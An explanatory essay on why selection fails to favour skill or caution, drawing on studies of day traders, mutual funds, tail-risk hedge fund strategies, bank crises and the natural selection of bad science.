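Experienced traders hardly responded to their losses. Among people with at least 50 days of day trading behind them, those who had lost money overall had a 95.3 per cent chance of day trading again within the next 12 months, compared with 96.4 per cent for those who had made money. The researchers sorted the traders again every month, so the small chances of quitting appear to be monthly and add up, which would explain why so many people quit. At those rates, 56 per cent of the losers and 64 per cent of the winners would still be trading a year later. If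 nobody new arrived and nobody moved between the groups, the ratio of losers to winners would halve about every five years, roughly ten times as fast as closures remove weak American factories.

The market nevertheless remained full of losing traders. In an average month, only 9 per cent of traders with 400 or more days of experience had made money over their careers. Barber and colleagues also divided traders into 12 groups by experience and past profit, and only the most experienced winners could expect to make money in future. On an average day, about 97 per cent of day traders were in the other groups. Over a year, fewer than 1 per cent of day traders were predictably profitable.

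A simple example in the 2018 study shows how newcomers keep unskilled money in a market. Each year 21 people take up speculation, and only one of them has any skill. The other 20 lose $1 each and leave after a year. The skilled one earns $1 a year for ten years and then retires. Eventually 10 skilled and 20 unskilled traders are active in any year, and together they lose $10 a year. Although selection removes every unskilled trader within a year, it raises the skilled share only from about 5 per cent of newcomers to a third of active traders. The share stays there because 20 more unskilled people arrive every year with fresh money. Skilled traders would each need a career of 180 years to make up 90 per cent of the market.

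Some economists think people trade to find out whether they have talent. Barber and colleagues reply that the average newcomer in a market like this should expect to lose money over a whole career (48 cents in the example) and so should never start. They think overconfidence explains more of the trading, though they cannot tell whether people start out overconfident or become so by taking too much credit for their wins. Others may trade for fun and treat their losses as the price of a hobby, so the losses give them no reason to stop. After Taiwan introduced a national lottery, trading on the stock exchange fell by about a quarter.

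### A century to recognise skill

Day traders get plenty of evidence about their skill. Suppose luck gives a trader's daily results a standard deviation of 2 per cent. An average loss of 0.24 per cent a day would then be distinguishable from bad luck, by the usual statistical standard, after about 280 trading days. A fund manager makes fewer independent bets, so has to wait much longer.

Statisticians measure how clearly a result stands out with a t-statistic, the average result divided by the typical size of the error that luck leaves in that average. In notes on fund performance, the economist John Cochrane points out that this error shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. For a manager who beats the market by an average of *α* a year, the expected t-statistic after *T* years is therefore about

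*t* = *α*√*T* / *σ*

where *σ* is the tracking error, the standard deviation of the yearly gap between the fund's return and the market's. A t-statistic of 2 is the conventional threshold. If the manager beats the market by 1 per cent a year with a tracking error of 5 per cent, reaching it takes (2 × 5/1)², or 100, years. An advantage of 2 per cent would take 25 years to detect, and one of half a per cent would take 400.

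After a century, the first manager still has only a 50 per cent chance of having passed the threshold, because luck could put the measured result on either side of it. After ten years, this skilled manager has about a 26 per cent chance of trailing the market, and an unskilled one has the same chance of having beaten it by at least 1 per cent a year. The formula also assumes that past returns show how risky the strategy is, which is false for strategies that look good until a crash.

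### Luck and skill in American funds

Even when researchers cannot judge any one manager, they can ask whether the track records of thousands of funds, taken together, look like luck. Fama and French (2010) did this in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* for 3,156 American share funds from 1984 to 2006. They compared each fund with a mixture of passive portfolios that carried similar risks. Then they subtracted the fund's average advantage or shortfall from its monthly returns, so that every fund matched its comparison portfolio on average. They drew 273 months at random, with repeats, and calculated every fund's record over those months. They did this 10,000 times to find the range of records that luck alone would produce.

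After fees, the real funds did worse than the imaginary ones at almost every rank. The median real fund had a t-statistic of about −0.6, compared with zero for the median imaginary fund, and only the top few per cent did about as well as the luckiest imaginary funds. When Fama and French added the fees back, both the best and the worst records were more extreme than luck would produce. So some managers had skill, and others made choices that reliably cost their investors money.

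Fund managers differed little in true ability. Fama and French estimated its standard deviation at about 1.25 percentage points a year, before fees. With a tracking error of 5 per cent, a manager one standard deviation above average would need 64 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. The funds in the study had an average record of about nine years.

These figures suggest that if investors closed the worst tenth of funds based on one year's results, the average skill of the remaining managers would rise by only about 0.06 percentage points a year. Waiting for ten years of results would raise the gain to about 0.15 points, still far less than the roughly one percentage point a year that investors pay in fees.

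*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) argues that Fama and French's method can miss skill even when some funds have large advantages. It also found that an earlier method, which had produced stronger evidence of skill, detects skill too often when no manager has any. The number of skilled managers therefore remains uncertain, and neither criticism makes an individual manager easier to judge.

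### Closures and repeat winners

Funds with bad records do close more often. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) ranked American share funds by their returns from 2016 to 2020. Over the next five years, 23 per cent of the funds in the bottom quarter closed or merged, compared with 10 per cent of those in the top quarter. At that rate, the ratio of funds with bad records to funds with good ones would halve about every 22 years. But a five-year record is a poor guide to skill. If skill varies as little as Fama and French estimate and the tracking error is 5 per cent, closures select for skill only about half as strongly as they select for good records. The ratio of weak managers to strong ones would then take about 45 years to halve, nearly as long as for American factories.

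Few top-performing funds stay at the top. Of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021, none stayed there in each of the next four years, but chance alone would have left fewer than one. Of the funds in the top half, 4.5 per cent stayed there throughout, slightly below the 6.25 per cent that chance would produce.

Other periods look different. Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29 per cent stayed there for the next two years, far more than the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. But among small-company funds, 58 per cent of the best quarter in 2016–2020 fell to the worst quarter in 2021–2025. Neither result would be likely if each manager's luck were independent. Many funds probably held similar kinds of shares, which did well together for some years and then badly together. Someone who picks funds by their rank may therefore be picking an investment style just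 before it starts to do badly.

Decades of fund closures have not produced an industry that beats the market. *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of the active American large-growth funds that existed two decades ago have closed and fewer than 1 per cent outperformed over the whole period. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of active large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026.

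Managers could have improved and still produced these figures. Active investors as a group cannot beat the market before costs, because active and passive investors together own the whole market and passive investors earn its average return. One active investor can therefore beat the market only if others trail it. If every active investor became better at valuing companies, share prices would be more accurate, but the investors' average return would still trail the market by their costs.

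### Skill that disappears as money arrives

In 2004 Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed a model in which investors find skilled managers, yet funds that beat the market do not keep beating it. Managers in the model have lasting differences in ability, but a larger fund is harder to run well because it can put only so much money into its best ideas and its trades move prices. Investors put money into funds that have done well until they can no longer expect those funds to beat the market.

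Suppose one manager could beat the market by 4 per cent a year with a very small fund, and another by 2 per cent. Each charges 1 per cent a year, and every extra $100 million under management lowers the return by one percentage point. Money flows into the first fund until it reaches $300 million and into the second until it reaches $100 million. Investors in both then earn exactly the market return after fees. In this model, selection moves more money to the more skilled manager, but the inflow removes the evidence of skill from the returns. The skill is visible only in the size of the fund and the yearly fees, which are $3 million compared with $1 million.

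So managers may be skilled even if their performance doesn't persist. Fama and French reject the full model because it predicts that investors will match the market after fees, and most funds in their data fell short. They also object that the model's investors all beat the market before costs, which is impossible for investors as a group. Neither objection rules out a weaker version, in which new money reduces a skilled manager's advantage while many investors stay in bad funds. In Fama and French's data, larger funds performed somewhat worse before fees than the full sample. That could be because size reduces returns, or because funds grew large through luck that then ran out.

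### What observers learn from survivors

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole population by the members that remain. Fund companies can exploit it by starting several funds privately and opening only the successful ones to the public. If, for three years, a company ran ten funds with no skill, each with a tracking error of 5 per cent, the best would typically have beaten the market by more than 4 per cent a year. Fama and French reduced this problem by leaving out funds until they reached a minimum size.

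The bias can also spread bad practices. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Jerker Denrell argued that managers see too few failures because failed firms disappear. Risky practices can then look profitable even if they make no difference to average performance. Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn 5 per cent, while half of 100 bold firms earn 40 per cent and the other half lose 30 per cent and close. Both groups average 5 per cent, but an observer who sees only the surviving firms finds the bold ones earning 40 per cent and may conclude that boldness raises returns.

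Krakovsky (2004) recounts that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised them for persisting after early failures and winning support from sceptics. Denrell realised that failing spectacularly takes the same qualities, because a person has to stick with a bad idea and persuade others to pay for it. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said they were interested in success.

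Imitation can spread practices faster than bankruptcy does, but managers who copy the survivors tend to copy their risks too, so the population may become more reckless without becoming more competent.

### When the top performers are not the best

Even an observer who sees every failure can go wrong by copying the most successful. In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a simulation in which five million players each played 50 rounds of a game. Each player started with a random skill level and a random value for how strongly the result of one round affected the next. As the health website The Doctor Will See You Now explains, a win made another win more likely, and a loss made another loss more likely. The players with the very best scores were less skilled, on average, than those just below them.

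A player of average skill whose later rounds always repeat the result of the first has a 50 per cent chance of winning all 50 rounds of a game. A much better player, with an 80 per cent chance of winning each round regardless of earlier results, would typically win about 40 rounds and would win all 50 only about once in 70,000 games. A perfect score is therefore mainly a sign that early luck carried over, while 40 wins are more likely to reflect skill.

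Denrell and Liu also tested whether people notice this. The University of Warwick reports that 58 per cent of participants assumed the most successful players were the most skilled, despite clear feedback and rewards for accuracy.

Pop music may follow a similar pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts in the American charts between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single typically peaked between 40 and 45. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 did best with their next single. Chart positions measure popularity rather than musical skill, but a record company deciding whom to sign would still do better with acts that peaked between 22 and 30 than with those that reached the top 20.

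When luck lasts, selection can also fail to favour skill in the long run. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, half of them skilled on average. A firm's performance was its skill, either 1 or 0, plus luck that it drew once and kept for life. In each period the worst tenth closed, and newcomers with an even chance of being skilled replaced them. When luck followed a bell curve, the skilled share kept rising. When luck came from a distribution with many more extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back almost to 50 per cent.

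After many periods, only firms with extreme results were left, and extreme results came almost entirely from luck. With the second distribution, a firm that scores 2 has a 71 per cent chance of being skilled, but one that scores 20 has only a 53 per cent chance.

The decline disappeared when firms drew new luck in every period, because each period was then a separate test of skill. Fund managers are closer to this case. Much of their luck changes from year to year, so closures should slowly favour skill. But a software company whose first big contract made its product the industry standard may benefit from that luck for decades. In an industry of such companies, the firms that have survived longest may be worse to copy than those that have survived only a few periods.

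## When winning strategies hide a rare large loss

A strategy can also look good for decades because the disaster that would ruin it has not happened yet. A landlord who never insures a building saves the premium every year until the building burns down. Such a small chance of a very large loss is called tail risk, and most track records contain no sign of it. People who take tail risks may outperform their rivals for a whole career, sometimes without knowing about the risk.

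### A disaster that one trader underestimates

Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Two traders with equal wealth bet on it as Ana and Ben bet on rain, dividing their money between the outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. One knows the true chance. The other is careless and thinks it is 0.1 per cent. In every calm year, the ratio of the careless trader's wealth to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 0.999/0.99, a rise of about 0.9 per cent. In a disaster, the ratio falls to a tenth of its previous level, because the careless trader staked only a tenth as large a share of their wealth on that outcome.

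The logarithm of the ratio changes by an average of

0.99 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × ln(0.1) ≈ −0.014

a year. This loss is the relative entropy of the careless belief, so the careless trader eventually loses nearly everything. But 74 per cent of 30-year periods contain no disaster, and at the end of those the careless trader has 57 per cent of the pair's wealth. Someone who looked at 100 separate markets of this kind after 30 years would find the careless trader ahead in about 74 of them. Even a century has a 37 per cent chance of passing without a disaster, which would leave the careless trader with 71 per cent. Once a disaster does come, it takes about 254 calm years to make up the loss.

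A statistician with no money at stake would do no better. Her probabilities would again match the traders' shares of the wealth, so after 30 calm years she would give the wrong belief a probability of 57 per cent. Her reasoning would be sound, because calm years are slightly more likely if disasters are rarer. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculates that if an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, estimating that chance directly with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 475 years of records.

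### Average growth and growth over time

The arithmetic mean of growth factors is their ordinary average, while the geometric mean is the constant factor that would give the same final result. The yearly growth factor of the traders' wealth ratio has an arithmetic mean of exactly 1, so by this measure carelessness costs nothing. Its geometric mean is 0.986, a decline of 1.4 per cent a year. The two means differ because growth factors multiply, so reversing a 90 per cent fall takes a tenfold rise.

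Reproduction is also multiplicative, so a lineage's success over many generations depends on its geometric mean fitness, as *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains. Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it raises the geometric mean but lowers the arithmetic mean. The classic example is an annual plant whose seeds do not all germinate in the first year. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* cites clear demonstrations of this in desert plants.

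*Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* describes a simple version of the biologist Dan Cohen's model. A seed that germinates in a good year produces many new seeds, and one that germinates in a bad year produces none. A seed that stays in the ground usually survives to the next year. Suppose one year in ten is bad, a germinating seed produces five seeds in a good year, and a dormant seed has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Plants whose seeds all germinate multiply by 4.5 a year on average, but the first bad year wipes them out. The best long-run strategy is to keep about 12 per cent of the seeds dormant, which lowers the arithmetic mean growth rate from 4.5 to about 4.1 but raises the geometric mean from zero to 3.1.

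So selection can produce caution in organisms that cannot foresee anything. In this example, droughts come about every ten generations and immediately wipe out any lineage without dormant seeds. Selection for caution is harder if bad years come once a century. The best share of dormant seeds is then only about 1.2 per cent, and lineages that keep none grow about 1 per cent more than cautious ones in each good year. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* points out that selection may be too weak to produce the best strategy when a population rarely meets the conditions that strategy guards against.

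The geometric mean is not a complete guide to survival either. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that divided their offspring between two habitats. In the risky habitat, numbers rose by 20 per cent in two-thirds of generations, on average, and fell by 30 per cent in the rest. In the safe one, they fell by 2 per cent every generation. Sending all the offspring to the risky habitat gives the highest arithmetic mean, and sending about 85 per cent gives the highest geometric mean. In the simulations, a mixture also gave the best chance of survival, but the best proportion depended on how many generations the researchers counted. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, however, argues that the geometric mean remains a sound criterion over limited periods and when a lineage might die out along the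 way.

The choice of period matters a lot for people. A trader who will retire in 30 years has a 74 per cent chance of doing better by underestimating the disaster.

### Track records that anyone can produce

Lo showed how good such a record can look with an imaginary hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that usually keep their methods secret. This one sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These options pay their buyers if the index falls below a set level, in this case about 7 per cent under its value at the time of sale, so selling them is like selling insurance against a crash. Lo calculated that, at actual market prices from 1992 to 1999, the fund would have returned 2,721 per cent in total, compared with 367 per cent for the index, and lost money in 6 of the 96 months, compared with 36 for the index.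 It would have lost 18 per cent in August 1998 and 16 per cent in September, but still finished that year up 87 per cent.

Anyone who saw the fund's trades would know the manager had no special skill. But Lo describes a second imaginary fund that reproduces an option's payoff by constantly buying and selling ordinary shares. An investor with a full list of its holdings in 500 companies could still miss the risk.

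Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved that the problem is general. In their example, Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 contracts for $100,000 each. Each contract pays the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10 per cent chance, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, occurs during the year. Oz puts all the fund's money into government bonds that yield 4 per cent. If the event doesn't occur, the fund makes 15.5 per cent that year. If it does, the fund pays out $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz charges the usual fees of 2 per cent of the fund each year plus a fifth of any return above that of the bonds. Over five years, his expected income is more than $19 million, and he has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding a crash.

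More generally, a manager with no skill can multiply a fund by a factor *x* relative to a benchmark, with probability 1/*x*, by selling bets that wipe out the fund the rest of the time. On average, the fund gains nothing over the benchmark. If the manager does this every year to match a skilled manager who reliably beats the benchmark by a fraction *α*, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 + *α*)^(−*T*). At 3 per cent a year, that chance is 74 per cent over ten years and 55 per cent over twenty. Since ordinary fees are never negative, the unskilled manager can expect to earn at least 74 per cent of what the skilled one earns over ten years.

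Fining managers for bad results does not separate skilled managers from impostors. Suppose each manager must leave a $10 million deposit for ten years and loses it if the fund crashes. The skilled manager could have invested that money privately and beaten the benchmark by 34 per cent, so will run the fund only for fees of more than about $3.4 million. The impostor has a 74 per cent chance of earning the fees and a 26 per cent chance of losing the deposit, so breaks even on average when the fees are also about $3.4 million. Any deposit large enough to deter an impostor who doesn't mind risk therefore deters the skilled manager too. In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme based on returns alone can tell the two apart. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after losses does not solve the problem unless investors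 can also see what the managers are doing.

The proof shows that impostors can do this but doesn't establish how many do. Foster and Young cite a study by Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik, who found that the returns of many hedge funds resemble those from selling insurance against a crash. The managers may not have intended this, since a manager may sincerely believe in a strategy that has worked for ten years. Investors who move their money to the funds with the best records will reward both that manager and the impostor.

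### Rajan's warning and the reply

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a conference of central bankers in August 2005 that competition was spreading tail risk through the financial system. His paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005), describes how bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned mostly fixed salaries and faced little competition. They had little to gain from a risky loan, and depositors who lost confidence could withdraw their money and ruin the bank. This made bankers extremely cautious, but the system was inefficient and gave customers little choice.

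By 2005 much of the money had moved to investment managers whose pay depended on beating their competitors. Good returns attracted much more money than bad returns drove away, so managers had more to gain from risk than to lose. They could earn a little extra by taking risks that investors did not notice, such as guaranteeing other companies' debts. They also had a reason to copy their competitors' investments, because investors forgive a loss that everybody shares. A manager who stayed out of a boom might lose customers long before prices fell.

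Donald Kohn, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, disagreed. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) replied that most managers worked for institutions that expected to be in business for a long time, and that it was not in those institutions' interest to hide risks or endanger their reputations. He expected the institutions to pay their staff accordingly. He also noted that output and inflation had become steadier over the previous twenty years and that lending had continued through the stock market losses of 2001 to 2003.

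A long-lived company has a reason to avoid ruin, but Kohn's reply assumes that it can recognise the risk and keep its customers while less careful rivals report higher profits. The steadiness he cited was also weak evidence about a disaster that might come once in several decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, Chu wrote in the newspaper column *Last laugh for the luddite* that Rajan's claim to have foreseen it was "unimpeachable". Rajan had said that such a crisis was possible, not that it would happen, but he had identified one of its main features, which was banks' dependence on markets that might stop working when banks most needed them.

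### The same banks in two crises

If crises removed bad practices, or taught banks to give them up, banks that suffered in one crisis should do no worse than others in the next. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) tested this in *This Time Is the Same*, using 347 American banks and other lenders that existed in both 1998 and 2006. In August 1998 Russia stopped paying some of its debts, and investors around the world sold risky assets. For each bank, the researchers compared the fall in its shares from the start of that month to their lowest point of the year with the shares' performance from July 2007 to December 2008.

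For each percentage point a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost a further 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. The fifth of banks that did worst in 1998 returned 23 percentage points a year less in the later crisis than the fifth that did best. The gap was still 17 points after the researchers allowed for size, debt and other differences. Banks that had done badly in 1998 were also more likely to fail. The average failure rate was 7.5 per cent, and it was about 5 percentage points higher for banks whose fall in 1998 was one standard deviation worse than average.

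The result was no different for banks that had kept the same chief executive, so one person's appetite for risk does not explain it. The pattern appeared only among the larger half of the banks, some of which may have expected a government rescue. It was no stronger among the very largest, which had the best reason to expect one. Banks that did badly in both crises had typically grown faster beforehand and relied more on short-term borrowing, which lenders can quickly withdraw. Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2012), which covers the published version, describes the findings as consistent with a lasting risk culture or a business model that leaves a bank sensitive to crises.

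The head of Lehman Brothers told a newspaper in March 2008 that the firm had learned "a ton" in 1998, but it went bankrupt six months later. By contrast, Goldman Sachs arranged longer-term funding in 2004 at the urging of an executive who remembered 1998. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also note that a risky business model might have been profitable enough in good years to be worth the danger to shareholders.

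The failure of 26 of the 347 banks from 2007 to 2009 did little to change the population. If the chance of failure rose roughly linearly with losses in 1998, the Price equation implies that these failures improved the remaining banks' average on that measure by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Weak banks that survived may also have shrunk, which would add to the effect. After 2008, regulators required banks to hold more capital and steadier funding, so any greater caution since then may be due more to the rules than to selection.

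Some banks were still taking similar risks in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had grown very fast, and most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. It had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and it failed in March after depositors rushed to withdraw. Its bond losses were a different problem from the bad mortgages of 2008, but fast growth and funding that could be withdrawn overnight were also common among the banks that did badly in 1998 and 2008. Credit Suisse, which had done relatively well in 2008, also had to accept a rescue takeover that month. One of its senior executives had told Fahlenbrach's team that it did well in 2008 because it had learned so much from 1998. These few failures show that the 2008 crisis had not ended such practices, but they don't show how common the practices were in 2023.

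### Separate failures and shared ones

Whether disasters give careful firms an advantage depends partly on whether they strike firms independently. Suppose careless firms grow 3 per cent a year faster than careful ones, but each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a disaster that closes it. If the disasters are independent and there are many firms, the careless group loses about 1 per cent of its members a year and still grows about 2 per cent faster than the careful group. Careless firms take over the industry, although every one of them eventually fails. If carelessness added only half a per cent to growth, careful firms would take over instead, with the ratio of careless to careful business halving about every 137 years.

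Now suppose the same disaster hits all the careless firms at once. If the two groups start out equal, the careless firms have a 63 per cent chance of being wiped out within a century. If the disaster hasn't come by then, they have 95 per cent of the industry. The careful firms are certain to win eventually, provided some of them still exist when the disaster comes.

Shared disasters can therefore select for caution more strongly than separate ones. *Courting disaster* explains that fitness varies most between generations when a single disaster affects the whole population, and this variation lowers its geometric mean. In the simulations in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, safe choices evolved more readily when the results of risky ones were correlated among individuals. A rare event can also select for the risky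 choice. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* simulated animals exposed to occasional floods, and nearly every population settled on a single behaviour, nesting either on the ground or just above flood level.

A financial crisis differs from a flood because careless banks can cause careful ones to fail. When banks and funds with heavy losses sell assets to raise cash, prices fall, and everyone who holds similar assets loses wealth. Lo describes how investments that had seemed unrelated suddenly fell together in 1998. In his model, two funds whose returns have an overall correlation of less than 1 per cent can move almost exactly together in a catastrophe. A bank that avoided the original mistake may therefore still fail, in which case selection does not favour its caution.

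Rescues weaken selection further. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had rarely had a losing month, lost 44 per cent of its capital in August 1998. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that its collapse would damage the large banks that had lent to and traded with it, and arranged for 14 of them to put in about $3.6 billion. Even a partial rescue can reverse the result of competition. In the example of the two traders, a disaster cuts the careless trader's relative wealth to 10 per cent of its previous level. If a rescue kept it above 41 per cent, the careless trader would win in the long run.

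### Where caution has lasted

Reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, sell protection against hurricanes and earthquakes. Lo notes that they take tail risks knowingly and set aside capital for them. They also get more feedback than someone exposed to a single disaster. A reinsurer that covers 100 unrelated disasters, each with a 1 per cent chance a year, has a 37 per cent chance of a year without claims and less than a 1 per cent chance of five such years in a row. It therefore finds out quickly if it charges too little. That advantage disappears if the risks are connected in hidden ways, as they were in the markets of 1998.

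Competition selects for caution in Dutta and Radner's model of firms with uncertain profits. Blume and Easley add that the surviving firms can attract investment, so cautious firms come to make up nearly the whole industry if new firms' behavior varies enough.

Rajan's bankers of the 1950s were cautious for another reason. Regulation protected them from competitors who might have taken more risk. In a partnership with unlimited liability, each partner may have to pay the firm's debts out of personal savings, so a partner who expects to stay for decades has a strong reason to ask what could go wrong. Rajan's milder suggestion was that managers should keep some of their own wealth in the funds they run. Foster and Young's proof implies that this would not keep out impostors who are indifferent to risk, but it may restrain managers who fear losing their savings.

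Personal liability works only if the people who are liable understand the risks. Members of Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, traditionally had unlimited liability, but most left the decisions to professional underwriters. Many members lost heavily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly on policies that covered illnesses caused by asbestos. The underwriters had sold some of those policies decades earlier, and the premiums had looked like profit for years.

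## When survival depends on a score and not on competence

An underwriter's yearly profit is a proxy, a score that stands in for the competence people want to measure and determines who survives. Universities hire scientists partly by counting their papers, and companies promote managers who meet production targets. People use such scores because the outcomes they care about arrive late or are hard to observe. But selection then favours whatever raises the score, and careless work sometimes raises it most.

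### Selection on a stand-in

In the Price equation, selection changes average competence by the covariance between competence and fitness. If fitness depends only on a score, and competence rises or falls steadily with that score, the change is

Δ*C* = *r* × Δ*S*

Here Δ*S* is the rise in the average score and Δ*C* is the change in average competence, both in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between score and competence. Suppose removing the lowest-scoring tenth raises the average score by 0.2 standard deviations. Average competence then rises by 0.1 if *r* is 0.5, but falls by 0.1 if *r* is −0.5, perhaps because competent people work more slowly.

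Even if a score correlates with competence, selecting on it does not guarantee lasting improvement. Suppose the number of papers a laboratory publishes depends equally on talent and haste, which are uncorrelated. Removing the least productive tenth of laboratories raises the average of each by about 0.14 standard deviations. But students can copy hasty methods much more easily than talent. If new laboratories inherit all of the haste and none of the talent, ten rounds of selection raise average haste by about 1.4 standard deviations and leave average talent unchanged, even if nobody cheats or notices that haste helps. This estimate ignores the loss of variation caused by selection.

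### A population of honest laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled this process with 100 simulated laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a certain power, *W*, which is its chance of detecting a true effect. It also has a level of effort, *e*, from 1 to 100, which is the care it takes to avoid false positives (results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis). Its false-positive rate is

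α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

All laboratories start with a power of 80 per cent and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Careful work takes longer, so a laboratory's chance of starting a study in any round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀*e*. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These formulas give the following results for laboratories with a power of 80 per cent:

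| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false | True discoveries per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% | 5.0 |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 88% | 8.0 |

The least careful laboratory makes the largest number of true discoveries, because the model assumes that carelessness doesn't reduce statistical power. But readers can't tell which eight of its 68 papers are right.

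After each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most credit for its publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's traits, occasionally with a small random change. This copying represents students who set up their own laboratories and researchers who adopt a successful group's methods. No laboratory cheats or changes its methods to publish more.

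With power held fixed, effort fell and false discoveries increased. When power could change but effort was fixed, laboratories ended up with methods that confirmed every hypothesis. Smaldino and McElreath consider the second result unrealistic because no real group could get away with using such methods.

They then let laboratories replicate published studies, on terms that strongly favoured replication. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that a new finding earned. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Frequent replication could make careful laboratories better off on average. But as in Denrell and Liu's game, the top performers were not the most competent. A few careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and earned the most credit, and the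 program copies only the one with the most credit out of each ten.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rewrote the program and obtained the same main results, but found a coding error in the original that kept a laboratory's inherited tendency to replicate from affecting how often it did so. In the corrected version, laboratories do almost nothing but replications after about 730,000 rounds, because even careless replications are certain to be published. Once effort has fallen far enough, careless new research earns more, and replication declines again.

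### Evidence from real science

Competition for scientific jobs favours long publication lists. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures from the French research agency CNRS, where newly hired evolutionary biologists averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

There is also evidence that poor methods persist. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen urged researchers to run studies with more statistical power, which usually means including more people. Low-powered studies cost less to run, but they miss real effects, and a larger share of their positive results are false. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24 per cent, with no sign of improvement over time.

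This would make sense if selection for output had outweighed half a century of advice. But researchers who misunderstood statistics, or who knowingly chose small studies, could have produced the same flat trend. Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, cites a model in which scientists help their careers most by deliberately running small studies with 10 to 40 per cent power, and half of what they publish is wrong. The data also show no improvement in methods, whereas Smaldino and McElreath's model predicts that methods get worse.

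More recent evidence comes from SCORE, a project that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). One of its studies, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. It again found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 151 claims, or 55 per cent. It also judged success in thirteen ways, which gave figures from 29 to 75 per cent.

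The New York Times (2026) reports that an earlier project matched the original results of only 39 per cent of 100 psychology papers. The projects covered different fields, so the difference between 39 and 55 per cent is not evidence of progress. SCORE's papers also came too early to show the full effect of recent reforms. Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that many of the strictest rules on sharing data and methods came after 2018, and that nobody yet knows whether replication rates have risen since.

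Results are better when researchers simply rerun the original analysis on the original data. Saunders reports that they got the same answer for 85 per cent of economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023, compared with 53.6 per cent in SCORE, though part of this gap may reflect the difference in fields. Rerunning an analysis takes little work when authors share their files, but it is a much weaker test than collecting new data, because a badly designed study will give the same wrong answer each time. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that most results can be reproduced this way when data and code are available, but most papers still do not provide them.

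### Making careful work pay

In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) assumed that effort also helps a laboratory choose better hypotheses, for example by allowing it to work out a theory first. In their main example, 1 per cent of a laboratory's hypotheses are true at minimum effort, and up to 25 per cent at high effort. Laboratories then settled at high effort with few false positives, even without replication. But when every laboratory's hypotheses had a 25 per cent chance of being true regardless of effort, effort collapsed as before.

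Effort survives in the first case because only positive results count. When a careful laboratory becomes slightly less careful, it tests more false hypotheses but still recognises most of them as false, so it publishes less.

That protection works only against small changes. By the model's formulas, a laboratory that dropped straight to minimum effort would confirm everything it tested and publish at least three times as much as a careful one. Stewart and Plotkin accept that careless science is probably a stable outcome in every field. In their model, then, competition for papers can preserve careful work where it already exists, provided theory is good enough to separate strong hypotheses from weak ones. Careful work is easier to maintain if institutions require a fixed amount of replication, but in most versions of the model, laboratories that can choose stop replicating.

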